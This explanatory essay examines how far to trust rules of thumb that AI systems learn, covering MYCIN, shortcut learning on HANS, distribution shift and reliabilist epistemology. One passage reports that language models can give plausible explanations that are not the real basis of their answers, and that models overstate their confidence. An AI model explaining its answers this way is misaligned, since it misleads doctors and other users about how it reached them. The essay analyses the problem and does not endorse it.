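# How far to trust rules of thumb that AI systems learn from experience

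## What a learned rule of thumb is, and what makes it reliable or justified

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems use rules that nobody wrote. A program that filters e-mail or plays chess searches a large number of past cases for regularities that link some feature of a case (the cue) to the right answer, then applies them to new cases. Such a regularity is called a learned heuristic, or learned rule of thumb. It usually gives a good answer but is not guaranteed to, and often even the people who built the system cannot explain why it works.

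How far to trust a rule like that depends on how often it gives the right answer and on whether anyone knows why it does. A rule can have an excellent record without anyone knowing why it works, and it can also fail often despite a good reason behind it.

### Heuristics and algorithms

In computer science, a heuristic contrasts with an algorithm. Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984), in *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of their book on a 1970s medical advice program, explain the difference with a safe that has three dials. The algorithm is to try every combination in turn. With a hundred positions on each dial, that could take a million attempts, but it cannot fail. The heuristic is to listen for the tumblers to drop into place, which is far quicker but sometimes doesn't work. They add that few medical problems have an algorithmic solution that is both practical and valid,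 so doctors have to combine settled physiology with rules based on judgment and associations they have seen hold in practice.

The Stanford computer scientist Douglas Lenat described heuristics as "compiled hindsight" in *The Nature of Heuristics* (1980). Each one condenses a number of past episodes into advice that would have saved time had it been available earlier. To explain why hindsight should help with the future, Lenat assumed continuity. If a situation changes only slightly, the actions that suit it also change only slightly, so whatever worked before will probably work again in similar circumstances. He did not think this was strictly true, but he called it a useful fiction, worth acting on when the world is complicated and one's knowledge of it has gaps.

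Outside the range where it works, a rule of thumb can be worse than no rule at all. "Catch a falling object" is usually a good rule, but following it with a hot soldering iron will burn your hand. "Draw a diagram" is a powerful way to test a conjecture in plane geometry but a terrible one in real analysis, because anyone who sketches a function sketches a smooth one, and the picture then has properties that the conjecture doesn't assume.

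Lenat had seen this in his own program, AM, which searched for interesting mathematical concepts. He gave it about a hundred concepts from set theory and 243 heuristics, and it progressed to the natural numbers and arithmetic. When it moved into number theory with only its set-theory heuristics, a much larger share of its definitions were useless (one was the class of numbers that are both odd and even). Lenat wrote the heuristics by hand, so AM is not a case of learning from data, but the same rules that had worked earlier became less useful when the subject changed.

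### Three ways for the reasons to be missing

An explicit justification is a stated reason why a rule holds, from which one can work out when it will fail. The second half of that definition matters most. Someone who knows that tumblers make a noise as they fall can predict that listening will be useless on an electronic lock, without ever having tried one. Someone who knows only that listening opened the last twenty safes cannot. (Philosophers disagree about whether a good enough record can make up for this.)

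Justification can go missing in three ways, and they leave an outsider in quite different positions.

The people who build a system may write down a rule without its reasons. The rules in MYCIN, the program in Buchanan and Shortliffe's book, had the form "if there is evidence of A and B, conclude that there is evidence of C". A doctor can read such a rule, disagree with it, and ask the expert who supplied it. But the rule does not state its exceptions, and the expert may not be much help either. Lenat remarked that experts rarely think about their rules of thumb in concrete terms, and that such rules almost never appear in journals or textbooks.

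Training a neural network adjusts a very large number of numerical weights until the network's outputs match the answers in the training data. Any rule the network learns is spread across those weights rather than written down, so an outsider has to infer it from the network's behaviour, by testing the network on cases where two candidate rules would give different answers.

Language models can also state reasons that are not the ones that produced their answer. Suppose a model reads a patient's file in which a colleague has suggested a diagnosis. The model outputs that diagnosis, followed by a sensible paragraph about the symptoms. A doctor who reads the paragraph will expect a different answer for a patient with different symptoms. If the model's answer in fact followed the colleague's suggestion, the doctor's expectation is wrong, and the model's explanation caused the error.

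A model's explanation can read well without reflecting how the model reached its answer. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) scored models' explanations on how close they stayed in meaning to the question and on whether their steps contradicted each other. Both measures are useful, but an explanation could do well on both and have played no part in the answer.

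### Reliability

Reliability is the share of cases that a rule gets right. The figure means nothing until one has said which cases, and the set over which one counts is called the reference class. (How to choose it is an old philosophical problem in its own right.) If the cases in the class fall into several kinds, then

reliability = the sum, over all kinds of case, of (share of that kind) × (success rate on that kind).

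If a rule is right in 99% of familiar cases and 60% of unusual ones, and 5% of cases are unusual, its reliability is 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.9705, or 97.05%. If half are unusual, its reliability falls to 0.50 × 0.99 + 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.795, or 79.5%. The rule hasn't changed, but its errors have risen from about 3 in 100 cases to about 20 in 100.

The rule was also weak on unusual cases from the start. In a test of 1,000 cases, 50 of them unusual, it fails on 20 of the unusual cases and on nine or ten of the other 950. Anyone who looks only at the overall success rate of 97% will miss this weakness.

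### Distribution shift and calibration

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system learned from and those it now meets. Kannangara and Dutta (2026) give the usual formal definition in *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*, a study of small language models trained to imitate larger ones. Pairs of input and correct answer follow one probability distribution in training and a different one in use, and the system is judged by its expected accuracy under the second. This expected accuracy is the weighted sum above, with each input treated as its own kind of case. They note that standard training methods offer no formal guarantee about it.

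A shift can change the mix of cases or the relation between a cue and the correct answer. Suppose a program that reads handwritten digits for a post office gets 99% of neat digits right and 60% of scrawled ones. If the post office starts to serve a district with worse handwriting, the mix changes because scrawled digits turn up more often, but each shape still stands for the same digit. If the program is instead used in a country where people write the 1 with a long upstroke, so that it looks like the 7 in the program's training data, the relation changes because the same shape now stands for a different digit.

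The distinction has practical consequences. After a change of mix, anyone who knows the success rate on each kind of case can work out the new reliability by changing the weights in the sum. After a change of relation the success rates themselves are out of date, and it takes fresh cases with known answers to find the new ones. (There are statistical methods for monitoring both.)

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, tested what happens when a cue that was useful in training becomes misleading. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, to choose among five diagnoses from synthetic patient histories. Some of the histories included an early suggestion of a diagnosis, which added no clinical evidence but was correct in 70% of those training cases. In the test, the suggestion was always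 misleading. The model had learned to rely on it, and accuracy fell from 65.8% on histories without a suggestion to 37.0% on the same histories with one.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days is well calibrated if it rains on about seventy of them. Someone who gives every toss of a fair coin a 50% chance of heads is perfectly calibrated but cannot predict how any toss will land.

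How well a rule's stated confidence matches its accuracy also depends on the reference class, just as reliability does. Suppose the rule from the worked example states a confidence of 97% on every case. While 5% of cases are unusual, that figure almost exactly matches the rule's average accuracy. Once half are unusual, it is more than 17 percentage points too high. For the unusual cases alone, it is far too high whatever the mix, since the rule gets only 60% of them right. When Yuan and colleagues asked language models from 2023 and 2024 to state their confidence as a percentage, the figures were generally well above the models' actual accuracy, especially on test sets designed to defeat shortcuts.

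### Right for the wrong reason

A model can score well on a test by following a rule that nobody intended, and sometimes the training data fit that rule as well as the intended one. Gao and colleagues built a training set in which every example gave two numbers and an answer, with the first number two below the answer and the second two above it. "Add 2 to the first number" and "subtract 2 from the second" therefore both fit every example, but for the pair 17 and 5, the first rule gives 19 and the second gives 3. After ordinary training, Llama 3.1 8B followed the first-number rule on 65.3% of test pairs where the rules disagreed and the second-number rule on 34.7%.

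Starting each training example with a sentence about which number mattered did not help much. It did help to reward the model for producing the answer alongside a correct statement of the principle and penalise it for producing the same answer alongside a wrong one. The model then favoured the intended rule on 96% to 100% of test pairs, with no statement present at test time. A reason in words can therefore provide information that the examples lack, if the training makes use of it.

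The best-known real case concerns natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). The standard data set was MNLI, with 392,702 training pairs that crowdworkers had helped to write. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models did well on it partly by using a crude rule, the word-overlap heuristic, which is to answer "yes" if every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. The rule correctly gives "yes" for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". But it also gives "yes" when the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge", which does not imply the hypothesis.

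Nobody had caught this with the ordinary test set because pairs that break the rule are rare in MNLI. McCoy and colleagues counted the training pairs to which the rule applied and found that it gave the right answer on 2,158 and the wrong one on 261, a success rate of 89%. Even the 261 were weak evidence against the rule, because 133 of them had a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, and a model could handle those with a second crude rule about negation. The 261 pairs make up less than 0.07% of the whole data set. In a test set of 10,000 pairs with the same mix, a model that got every such pair wrong would lose only about seven points, too few for anyone to notice.

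So they built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a test of 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. It covers the word-overlap rule and two narrower versions of it: that a premise implies any unbroken run of its own words, and that it implies any complete grammatical unit within it. Each version of the rule gives the wrong answer on half of its pairs. The templates used only combinations of nouns and verbs that made sense either way round, so that a model could not rely on plausibility to answer.

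The test covered four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, a Google language model that was then state of the art and scored 84.1% on MNLI. All four were almost always right on pairs where the rule gives the right answer, but on pairs where it gives the wrong answer, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT scored 0% on the simplest kind of these pairs, in which the subject and object trade places.

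People also found HANS difficult, but in a different way. Crowdworkers averaged 76% accuracy and did about equally well whether the correct answer was yes (75%) or no (77%). That balance suggests that the overlap rule did not cause their errors.

McCoy and colleagues thought it unlikely that BERT failed because it was too weak to tell subject from object, since it had done well in earlier work on grammatical tasks that depend on that distinction. To test how much the training data mattered, they retrained the models on MNLI plus 30,000 HANS-like pairs, about 8% of MNLI's size. Most of the failures disappeared, and BERT's MNLI score barely changed (84.4%).

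However, when the pairs added for the repair included passive sentences that did not imply the hypothesis but left out those that did, BERT scored 0% on the missing kind. It had probably learned a new shortcut, that a passive premise does not imply the hypothesis.

Whether HANS changes the relation between cue and answer, or only the mix of cases, depends on which cue a system uses. *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes HANS as a shift in the correlation between word overlap and the correct answer. That is right for a model that relies on overlap, because the cue's reliability fell from 89% to 50%. But the English language did not change between MNLI and HANS, so for a reader who goes by the meaning of whole sentences, HANS only has more of the awkward pairs than usual. With a neural network, usually nobody knows which cue the system uses.

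### Later models on the same test

*UNMASK* (2026), a study of shortcuts in text classifiers, found that BERT with ordinary training still scored 84.6% on MNLI but 9.5% (plus or minus almost ten points) on the overlap pairs where the rule fails. Larger models did much better by 2024, but unevenly. Yuan and colleagues gave several of them 3,000 pairs for each version of the heuristic, with no worked examples in the prompt. The results below are for pairs where the rule gives the wrong answer, next to the score on ordinary MNLI pairs.

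| Model | Ordinary MNLI pairs | Word overlap | Unbroken run of words | Grammatical unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.6% | 100.0% | 73.5% | 80.0% |
| Gemini-Pro | 76.2% | 97.7% | 48.6% | 47.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.7% | 83.8% | 58.3% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 54.3% | 42.2% | 6.0% | 0.8% |

GPT-4 also scored about 96% on the pairs where the rule is right, so it was not just answering no to everything. By then the best model had mostly stopped making the simplest mistake, while Llama 2 13B still performed much like BERT.

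Adding worked examples to the prompt could lower scores. Llama 2 70B fell from 40.7% to 3.6% on the pairs where the overlap rule fails once the prompt contained three examples from MNLI. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) found the opposite in *Lost in Inference*. Llama 3.1 and Mistral models without chat training scored poorly on HANS with no examples and far better with a few. The results most likely differ because of where the examples came from. Yuan and colleagues took theirs from MNLI, where the overlap rule nearly always gives the right answer, whereas Madaan and colleagues seem to have taken theirs from HANS itself.

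Good results on HANS show that a model has dropped one shortcut, but MNLI contains others. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) deleted all the nouns from the sentence pairs, which should make the task nearly impossible. Every system that answered directly still kept 36% to 72% of its above-chance performance on MNLI. The same systems kept 14% to 29% on ANLI, a data set whose writers tried to fool strong models. Size made little difference. Two versions of the OLMo 3 model kept 70% and 68% on MNLI, though one was more than four times as large as the other. Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, kept about as much on ANLI (38%) as on MNLI (43%), but it was tested on only 400 items per task.

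To rule out that the models had memorised MNLI's answers during training, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis put together 368 new pairs from text published after 1 September 2026. Some were in the style of MNLI, and others lacked its best-known giveaways, such as a negation in the hypothesis when the answer is "contradiction". With the nouns removed, all eight language models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style pairs than on the others, though none of them could have memorised those pairs. When the researchers instead removed the small grammatical words that carry the giveaways, the advantage reversed.

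## Whether a good track record can stand in for reasons

When nobody knows which cue a system relies on, the best evidence for trusting it is usually its record of past answers. Well before neural networks came into wide use, philosophers were asking whether such a record is enough, because people often can't identify the cues they rely on either. Most of us can recognise a friend's voice on the telephone, for example, but couldn't say how.

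### Process reliabilism

Goldman (1979) argued in *What Is Justified Belief?* that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't give reasons for it. Philosophers call this process reliabilism. It rejects a traditional view that a belief is justified only if the believer can give such reasons. Goldman noticed that the sources of beliefs nearly everyone would call unjustified, such as wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation, often lead to error, while perception, memory and good reasoning mostly lead to truth.

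Forgotten evidence is a good example. Someone may have learned from an excellent source that Lincoln was born in 1809, then forgotten the source. They can no longer give a reason for believing the date. Goldman thought the belief was still justified, because a sound process had produced it and memory had preserved it.

He did not say how reliable a process has to be, only that it need not be perfect. He also left open whether reliability means how often a process is actually right or how often it would be right in other realistic circumstances. He thought people rarely separate the two because they assume the rates are about the same. The rates can differ widely for a learned rule of thumb, as they did for the word-overlap rule on MNLI and HANS.

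Goldman added that a belief is justified only if the person holding it heeds credible warnings about its source. In his example, Jones has accurate memories of being seven, but his parents, whom he has every reason to trust, falsely tell him that he had amnesia that year and that his memories of it are not real. Jones ignores them and keeps believing what he remembers. Goldman judged these beliefs unjustified, even though memory is reliable and the parents were lying, because Jones had evidence that should have made him stop. By the same standard, a hospital that ignores credible reports of a program's failures is not justified in relying on it, even if the reports later turn out to be wrong.

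### Norman and Truetemp

The philosopher Laurence BonJour objected to process reliabilism in 1980 with the case of a clairvoyant named Norman, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008). Norman's clairvoyance is perfectly reliable, but he has no evidence that he has such a power or that anyone could. One day he finds himself believing that the President is in New York, and he is right. Process reliabilism seems to imply that his belief is justified, but BonJour thought it plainly wasn't.

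Keith Lehrer's Mr Truetemp (1990) is a similar case. A surgeon secretly implants a device in Truetemp's head that measures the temperature and makes him think of the correct figure. Truetemp is slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so much, but he never looks at a thermometer. He correctly believes that it is 104 degrees, but Lehrer judged that he doesn't know it.

Reliabilists have several replies. Goldman later suggested that people keep mental lists of processes they have found reliable or unreliable, and judge a new case by its resemblance to something on a list. Clairvoyance resembles other supposed psychic powers, so Norman's belief looks unjustified. This explains the intuition but makes it a poor guide to anything new, since an unfamiliar process would look suspect however well it worked. Jack Lyons instead narrowed the theory. He holds that a belief that doesn't rest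 on inference is justified only if it comes from a system that developed through learning and inborn constraints, as eyesight does. Readers naturally imagine that Norman's power didn't develop that way.

*Reliabilism, Truetemp and New Perceptual Faculties* (Beebe 2004) looks at studies of real people who acquired a new sense and needed a long, difficult period to adapt. Beebe found that readers who understood how much Truetemp's brain would have to change no longer thought his beliefs unjustified. *On Mr Truetemp's Lack of Virtue* accepts Lehrer's verdict and faults Truetemp's conduct. He never practised reading the temperature as an archer practises shooting, and he showed no curiosity about where his thoughts came from, though the surgery caused this lack of curiosity.

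Neither man has ever checked his track record, which is what matters most here. If Norman wrote down 200 of his hunches, looked each one up in the newspaper and found 198 correct, he would have an ordinary reason to believe the next one. Goldman makes the same point in a footnote about an imaginary world where wishes usually come true. If people there discovered this from experience and relied on the discovery, he wrote, their beliefs would be justified in a straightforward way. Norman and Truetemp are therefore a problem for the claim that reliability is enough even when nobody has checked it, but much less of a problem for someone who relies on a program after testing it.

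Norman still couldn't tell from his notebook when his power will fail. He would have a reason to believe the hunch but no explanation of why hunches like it are right. The *Lecture Notes, Lehrer's Theory of Knowledge, Chapter 7* point out that both sides get some support from Ernest Sosa's distinction between "animal knowledge", which needs only the right connection to the truth, and "reflective knowledge", which needs a view of one's own reliability. The notebook would give Norman some reflective knowledge.

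The checks also have to be independent. In an example by Jonathan Vogel, a driver named Roxanne believes whatever her fuel gauge shows. Each time she looks, she notes that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full, and after many such notes she concludes that the gauge is accurate. Her record contains no errors, but it doesn't support her conclusion, because she took every entry about the tank from the gauge. A company that grades a program's answers with the same program, or with staff who have already seen its answers, risks the same mistake.

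### One judgment, many success rates

Even an honest record leaves a difficulty, because reliability belongs to a type of process and every judgment belongs to indefinitely many types. Goldman saw this in 1979, and *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman, 1998) developed it at length. For example, Smith looks out of the window on a sunny afternoon and sees a maple tree. The process that produced her belief was vision, but it was also identifying a tree from the shape of its leaves, and identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction (the window pane). Vision is fairly reliable, but people are very bad at identifying trees behind solid obstructions.

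The same thing happens with software. Suppose a nature reserve uses a program to name the animals in photographs from its automatic cameras, and its staff have checked 10,000 of the answers. Tonight camera 12 takes a picture, and the program labels it "fox".

| Past photographs counted | Number | Correct | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 10,000 | 9,400 | 94% |
| Taken at night | 1,000 | 700 | 70% |
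| Taken at night, labelled "fox" | 200 | 180 | 90% |
| Taken at night by camera 12, labelled "fox" | 20 | 8 | 40% |

All four rates are accurate, and tonight's picture belongs in every row. A ranger who wants to be at least 85% sure before acting should accept the label based on the first or third row, but reject it based on the second or fourth.

The last row fits the case most closely, but it covers only 20 photographs. Getting 8 of 20 correct is compatible with a true rate from about 22% to 61%. If the ranger keeps adding details, she ends up with a class that contains only tonight's picture, where the success rate is either 0% or 100% and nobody knows which.

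Conee and Feldman required a solution to pick out the relevant type by a general principle and match sensible judgments about which beliefs are justified, without bringing in the quality of the evidence under another name. They compared a theory without such a principle to the claim that "the suitable type" of horse wins races, which has no content until someone explains what makes a horse suitable. They thought the prospects for a solution were "worse than bleak".

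Beebe proposed a statistical answer, also described in the Stanford Encyclopedia. One identifies the broad procedure that produced the belief, then takes the widest class of its uses that cannot be divided into groups with different success rates. This would rule out the first three rows of the table. Dutant and Olsson replied in 2013 that the method either fails to single out one class or keeps dividing until it separates the correct answers from the mistakes, at which point "reliable" just means "true". Others rely on common sense, and there is some evidence that people agree when asked how somebody arrived at a belief. But they can use ordinary descriptions such as "she saw it", and there are no comparable ones for the steps inside a neural network.

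Reasons can help here in ways that more counting can't. Suppose the ranger learns that a neighbour walks a small red dog past camera 12 every evening. She then knows that the camera matters, and she could have known it before there were 20 photographs to count. She can also predict that the label will become trustworthy again if the neighbour moves away.

### Reliable where?

Dusi argues in *Reliabilist Epistemology Meets Bounded Rationality* that Goldman's definition has another gap, because it requires that a process usually lead to the truth without specifying where. Goldman listed failure to consider all the relevant evidence among the unreliable processes. Dusi's counterexample is a rule called take-the-best. In his example, someone uses several yes-or-no cues, such as whether a company is efficient, to judge which of two companies is more creditworthy. The thorough method is to weight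 every cue and add up the weights for each company. With take-the-best, the person checks the most dependable cue first. If it favours one company, they choose that company and ignore the remaining cues. Otherwise, they check the next cue.

Whether it is reckless for take-the-best to ignore the later cues depends on the weights. Suppose four cues have weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, and company A has only the first in its favour while company B has the other three. The thorough method, which adds up the weights, gives A 8 points and B 7, so A wins under both methods. Each weight is larger than all the later ones put together, so the later cues can never change the result. If the weights are 4, 3, 2 and 1 instead, B wins by 6 points to 4 under the thorough method, but A still wins under take-the-best.

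In an environment of the first kind, take-the-best is no less accurate for ignoring evidence, and it may be more accurate than a rule that weights all of it. The weights have to be estimated from past cases, and when there are few cases, the estimates contain a lot of chance error. A simpler rule is less exposed to this error because it requires fewer estimates.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues built a research programme on this idea, which they call ecological rationality. They hold that a heuristic is good or bad only in relation to an environment. Dusi mentions a study in which a rule based only on recognising players' names predicted Wimbledon matches better than experts or the official rankings. Presumably the rule worked because tennis players become famous by winning, so it should do badly wherever people become famous for something else.

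Dusi doesn't accept the programme's standard as it stands, because it only compares methods. A method that is right 30% of the time beats one that is right 20% of the time, but nobody should trust either. He proposes that a process is rational in a given environment if it usually leads to the truth there under normal conditions. Requiring normal conditions excludes luck, as in his example of a man who reads a broken thermometer while a guardian angel keeps adjusting the room's temperature to match it, so that every reading is true.

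This is an improvement, and it fits how people test software, which is always on a particular set of cases. It doesn't remove the generality problem, because an environment, like a process, can be described broadly or narrowly. But some features of an environment can be checked. Anyone with enough past cases can estimate the weights and see whether the condition for take-the-best holds. That condition is also an explicit justification for the rule, since the user can work out from it when the rule will fail.

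Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein gave a more practical test for human experts in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman had studied errors of judgment and Klein had studied people with impressive intuitions, such as fire commanders, and they had expected to disagree. They agreed that an intuition deserves trust if the environment is regular enough for cues to predict outcomes, and if the expert has practised long enough, with good enough feedback, to learn those regularities. Nurses in neonatal intensive care met both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test showed it, though at first they couldn't explain how. Stock pickers fail the first condition, however long they practise. Kahneman and Klein also warned that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold.

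Even plentiful feedback can lead people to the wrong conclusion. One example is a doctor in the early twentieth century who was good at predicting which of his patients would develop typhoid. He examined their tongues by touch and didn't wash his hands between patients, so he was probably giving them the disease. Because his record was excellent, more of the same feedback would only have made him more confident.

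Applying both conditions doesn't require knowing which cues an expert uses, which makes them attractive for opaque systems too. But they support trust only in the environment where the learning took place. MNLI gave BERT a regular environment and a correct answer for every training pair, and what BERT learned still failed on HANS.

### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, adapted Goldman's theory to computer simulations. Following Paul Humphreys, they call a process opaque to someone who cannot access and check every step that would justify its result. Large simulations are opaque to everyone because they have too many steps to check in a lifetime. If justification required such a check, scientists would not be justified in believing the results of large simulations. Durán and Formanek replace this check with evidence from outside the process, a view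 they call computational reliabilism.

They name four sources of such evidence. The first is verification and validation, or checking that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements. The second is robustness analysis, or checking whether the result holds when the model is changed. The other two are the history of successes and failures with similar methods, and the knowledge of the experts who build and use the simulation.

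Not all of these sources carry over to learned rules. Verification makes sense for a simulation because somebody wrote down the equations beforehand. A trained network has no separate statement of the rule it was supposed to learn, so engineers can check that the training program ran properly but can't check the rule against a specification. Trust in a learned rule therefore has to depend more on the other sources.

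In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the theory to machine learning. He groups the evidence into the algorithm's technical performance, the scientific practice around it, and how a research community comes to accept it as reliable. He also says that reliability requires more than a track record. An algorithm must have a propensity to give true answers, which past successes alone may not establish.

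Durán's main example is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of which showed people without convictions, and reported a score of 0.954. Durán takes this to mean that the network was right about 95% of the time. Strictly, it means that the network correctly ranks about 95% of pairs made by drawing one photograph at random from each group. When Wu and Zhang shuffled the labels and trained the network again, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had found a real difference between the two sets of photographs.

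Durán argues that this doesn't justify believing that a person is a criminal. He points out that high accuracy can come from carefully chosen data and settings, and Ptolemy's astronomy predicted well while being wrong about how the planets move. The share of flagged people who have convictions also depends on how common convictions are. Suppose the network correctly labelled 95% of people with convictions and 95% of people without, and the police used it in a town of 10,000 people where 100 have convictions. It would flag 95 of those 100 and 495 of the other 9,900, so only about 16% of the people it flagged would have a conviction.

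It is less clear that Durán can reach his verdict without the kind of reasons his theory was supposed to make unnecessary. His definition would make the network reliable if its answers were mostly true across the cases where people would use it. The strongest reason to doubt that they would be comes from background knowledge about crime. Convictions depend on what people do and on how the police and courts work, and nobody has a credible account of how the distance between a person's eyes would affect either. His comparison with the microscope also depends on background knowledge, since part of the case for trusting a microscope is that its makers used the laws of optics. Under computational reliabilism, scientists don't have to trace each step inside the machine, but they still need reasons from outside it to judge whether it is reliable.

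Koskinen's *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* raises a different objection. Scientists constantly depend on colleagues' work that they can't check themselves, and the usual defence is that they trust people who can be held to account for it. An AI system can't be held to account in this way, and if it is also opaque to everyone, no colleague can vouch for each of its steps either. Evidence of reliability may show that relying on the system is sensible, but the usual account of trust between scientists still doesn't cover that reliance.

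### London against Rudin

*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021) applies computational reliabilism to medicine and argues that doctors can have good reason to trust a program without seeing how it works. The philosopher Alex John London had reached a similar conclusion from the history of medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone understood how it relieved pain, and they still don't fully understand why lithium stabilises mood. They have also often had to abandon treatments based on plausible theories after proper testing. London argued that when knowledge of causes is this patchy, careful tests of accuracy matter more than an explanation, and that a rule that puts explanation first could lead to deaths.

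He wanted programs tested for a specific task, and he did not argue for trusting every program that scores well. He also warned against treating the associations a program finds as causes.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin took the opposite side in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She thought that when the data consist of meaningful items, such as age or test results, a model that people can read is often as accurate as one they can't. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial program with secret workings that American courts have used to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. A short list of rules was about as accurate on data from Florida. The list predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three.

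Rudin also rejected the common compromise of keeping the opaque model and adding a second one to explain it. If the second model's outputs always matched the first's, nobody would need the first. If they match 90% of the time, the second model misdescribes one decision in ten, and the user can't tell which.

London and Rudin disagree less than they seem to. London assumes that requiring explanations would mean giving up accuracy. If a readable model performs equally well, Rudin has the better case. A readable model also lets experts catch errors that tests on data similar to the training data would miss, such as a rule that asthma makes pneumonia less dangerous. But Rudin's evidence is strongest for tables of meaningful data. For tasks such as reading scans, it is harder to show in advance that a readable model will match the best opaque one. If none does, a hospital has to decide how much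 accuracy to give up to get reasons.

### Reasons for the person affected

A success rate is much more useful to someone who makes many decisions than to someone who has received just one and thinks it is wrong. A bank can be content with a rule that is right 95% of the time, but a rejected applicant wants to know whether they are among the other 5%, and for that they need to know what the decision was based on.

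The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on such a case in February 2025 (C-203/22). An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated the customer a poor credit risk. EU data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and the customer asked for it.

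The Court held that the company responsible must explain to the person, in a form they can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. It may be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

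The Court tied this right to the right to contest an automated decision. A customer who learns that a missed payment lowered the score can show that the payment was made on time. If the agency disclosed only its overall success rate, however high, the customer would have nothing to dispute.

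## MYCIN: medical rules recorded without their reasons

Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to help doctors diagnose and treat infections. A doctor who doubted its advice was better off than the Austrian phone customer, because the doctor could ask which rule lay behind the advice and read that rule in English. But the program could not explain why the rule was true.

During a consultation, MYCIN usually asked 50 or 60 questions about the patient. It then picked the most likely causes of the infection from a list of 120 organisms and recommended drugs.

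### Doctors' experience as if-then rules

MYCIN's rules came from specialists in infectious disease, who had learned from years of practice, and the program contained only the results of that learning. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* calls the work of turning an expert's knowledge into something a program can use "knowledge engineering". According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the final chapter of the same book, the team lacked the resources to try having a program work out rules from past cases.

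A good example is RULE543, the "steroids rule", which Clancey (1982), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, sets out in full. It has four conditions:

- the patient has meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain
- the evidence about the organism is only circumstantial
- the meningitis is bacterial
- the patient is taking corticosteroids.

If all four hold, there is evidence that the cause is *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (0.1).

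The numbers are certainty factors. To set one, the team asked an expert how much more strongly they would believe the conclusion once they knew that the conditions held. If experts had thought purely in probabilities, the answer would have been roughly

(probability with the evidence − probability without it) ÷ (1 − probability without it).

For example, if the chance of *E. coli* was 10% before anyone mentioned steroids and 46% afterwards, the certainty factor would be 0.36 ÷ 0.90 = 0.4.

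In practice, the experts' numbers also reflected how bad it would be to leave an organism untreated, and *Major Lessons from This Work* concludes that certainty factors are better understood as measures of importance than of belief. This makes them hard to check against results. If *E. coli* turned out to be rarer than a factor of 0.4 suggests, the expert may have misjudged how common it was or been deliberately cautious, and nobody could tell which from the number.

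Exact values mattered little, and experts never needed more than four or five levels of strength. However, MYCIN ignored any organism whose total was below a cut-off of 0.2, so RULE543 could put *Pseudomonas* on the list only if at least one other rule also supported it.

### What the WHY command could answer

Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* reproduces part of a consultation about a patient, J. Smith. MYCIN asked whether Smith was a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. The user typed WHY, and the program displayed a rule that if Smith was not a compromised host, Smith was not immunosuppressed. A second WHY produced the next rule up, that a patient who is not immunosuppressed has not received corticosteroids. A third produced RULE543, which required information about corticosteroids to identify the organism. The user then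 answered no to the original question, and MYCIN recorded that Smith was not on steroids without asking about them directly.

The WHY command worked because MYCIN kept a record of its goals and the rules that linked them, and each WHY moved one step up that record. A second command, HOW, moved down the record to show where a fact had come from. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, gives an example in which a user asked how MYCIN had established the result of a laboratory stain. MYCIN replied that the user had supplied it in answer to question 11.

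Smith's doctor's obvious next question would have been why steroids point to *E. coli*. Steroids weaken the immune system, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection. MYCIN could not give this explanation. It answered WHY with the rule that needed a piece of information and the goal that rule served, and the only goal above RULE543 was to find the organism.

MYCIN also could not explain the order of its questions. It might ask about alcoholism before steroids only because someone had entered the alcoholism rule first.

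The team kept some of the reasons. A rule's record had space for a justification, an author and references to the literature, but the program could only print this material as text. It could not use a justification to work out whether the rule suited a particular patient.

### The tetracycline rule

Another of MYCIN's rules was not to prescribe tetracycline, an antibiotic, to a patient under 8 years old. William Clancey, a computer scientist who joined the project in January 1975, found the rule so puzzling that he wrote an essay that April on why it was hard to understand. Clancey (1993) recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* that he knew what all the words meant but not why the rule was correct.

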